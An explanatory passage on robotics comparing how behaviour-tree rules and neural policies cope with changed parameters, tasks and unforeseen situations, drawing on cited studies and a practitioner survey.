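Whether neural policies adapt better than fixed rules, as they are reputed to, depends on what changes. A parameter can change, as when wheels wear down or the carrying team grows from 20 robots to 40. The task can change, as when the depot and the nest swap places. The robots can also meet a situation for which the controller has no suitable rule, such as a puddle that makes the wheels spin.

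| Change | Fixed rules | Rules optimised again | Neural policy with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter | work until a threshold no longer fits | a short search may be enough | depends on the particular network |
| Task | continue with the old task | new rules from the same modules, if these suffice | continues with the old task |
| No suitable rule | apply whichever branch matches | help only if the simulator includes the event | chooses some action, which may or may not be sensible |

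With 40 carrying robots on the same floor, the test "more than 3 neighbours?" would be true much more often, and the robots would spend their time avoiding one another. An engineer can see which number to raise. Searching for a new threshold is also quick, since there are only 40 possible values. With a neural policy, the engineer would have to retrain the network with the larger team.

Some networks cope with a changed parameter without retraining. Díez and Aznar's two policies have the same wiring and the same number of weights, but 15% noise barely affected one and halved the exploration of the other, while the handwritten rule lost only about 6%. An engineer therefore can't predict from the architecture how a policy will react to noise, and must test each trained network.

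A changed task requires a new controller, whether neural or human-readable. The five missions in Hasselmann and colleagues' study can serve as a test of how well design methods produce one, because each method received nothing new except the mission and its score. Both Chocolate and the neural methods produced controllers that worked in simulation, but only Chocolate's worked well on the robots. This favours rules that an optimiser can reassemble for each task. However, a full Chocolate search takes hours even on a computing cluster, so editing the tree by hand is faster for a small change, such as swapping the depot and the nest.

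In *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems*, Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on unforeseen situations. They reviewed 31 studies on adapting behaviour trees and sorted the reasons for adaptation into six categories: knowledge, perception, actuation, system, mission and environment. They then surveyed 46 robotics practitioners and researchers and interviewed six of them. Depending on the category, only 4–15% of respondents considered ordinary behaviour trees sufficient.

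For problems with sensors and motors, 78.6% of respondents wanted modules outside the behaviour tree, either alone or together with changes to the tree. A tree can react to a broken sensor, for example by stopping the robot, but it can't repair the readings. For changes to the mission, 63.6% preferred a solution within the tree. Rostamnia and colleagues call the overall difference between categories significant, although their test gives p = 0.076, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Separate tests for these two categories found clear differences. The survey collected opinions and did not ask respondents to compare behaviour trees with neural policies.

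Many respondents thought behaviour trees handle changes in the environment well, because the tree keeps re-checking its conditions. One interviewee added that "you can react [only] if you have a branch for it". A robot without a suitable branch still acts. In the carrying team, for example, a robot whose wheels spin in a puddle continues with SEARCH as long as its readings lead there. A network also produces an action for every input, but a reader has to run the network to find that action, whereas they can work out the tree's action in advance.

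A rule covers more unforeseen situations if it is written in general terms. "Obstacle closer than 20 cm?" works for a bookshelf that nobody had planned for, which "pillar ahead?" would miss. Networks can generalise too. In one of the new corridors, Díez and Aznar's better policy explored the area around a bookshelf, a kind of object absent from its training. It did much worse in the corridor with the narrow passage, where the layout differed most from the one it had learned.

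Rostamnia and colleagues describe several ways to change a tree when its branches no longer suffice:

- When a condition fails, software can insert a subtree whose known effect makes the condition true again. This requires a stock of actions with known effects.
- When a robot gains or loses a part, software can work out which actions are still possible and evolve a new tree from them.
- When the world no longer matches the robot's assumptions, a person can identify the affected part of the tree and adjust its thresholds.

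Only the third relies on a person being able to read the controller. The first two can leave the robot with a tree that nobody has reviewed. A language model that rewrites the code during a mission can do the same.

A neural policy could in principle keep learning on the robot, but Díez and Aznar warn that random changes to its weights could cause serious collisions, and their own policies stay fixed after training. One of Rostamnia and colleagues' interviewees says that companies typically shut a robot down and restart it when part of the system changes, for safety reasons. Where companies do this, neither rule-based nor neural controllers adapt while the robots are working. The relevant comparison is then how long it takes to edit or re-optimise the rules, or to retrain the network, and then to test the new controller on the real team.
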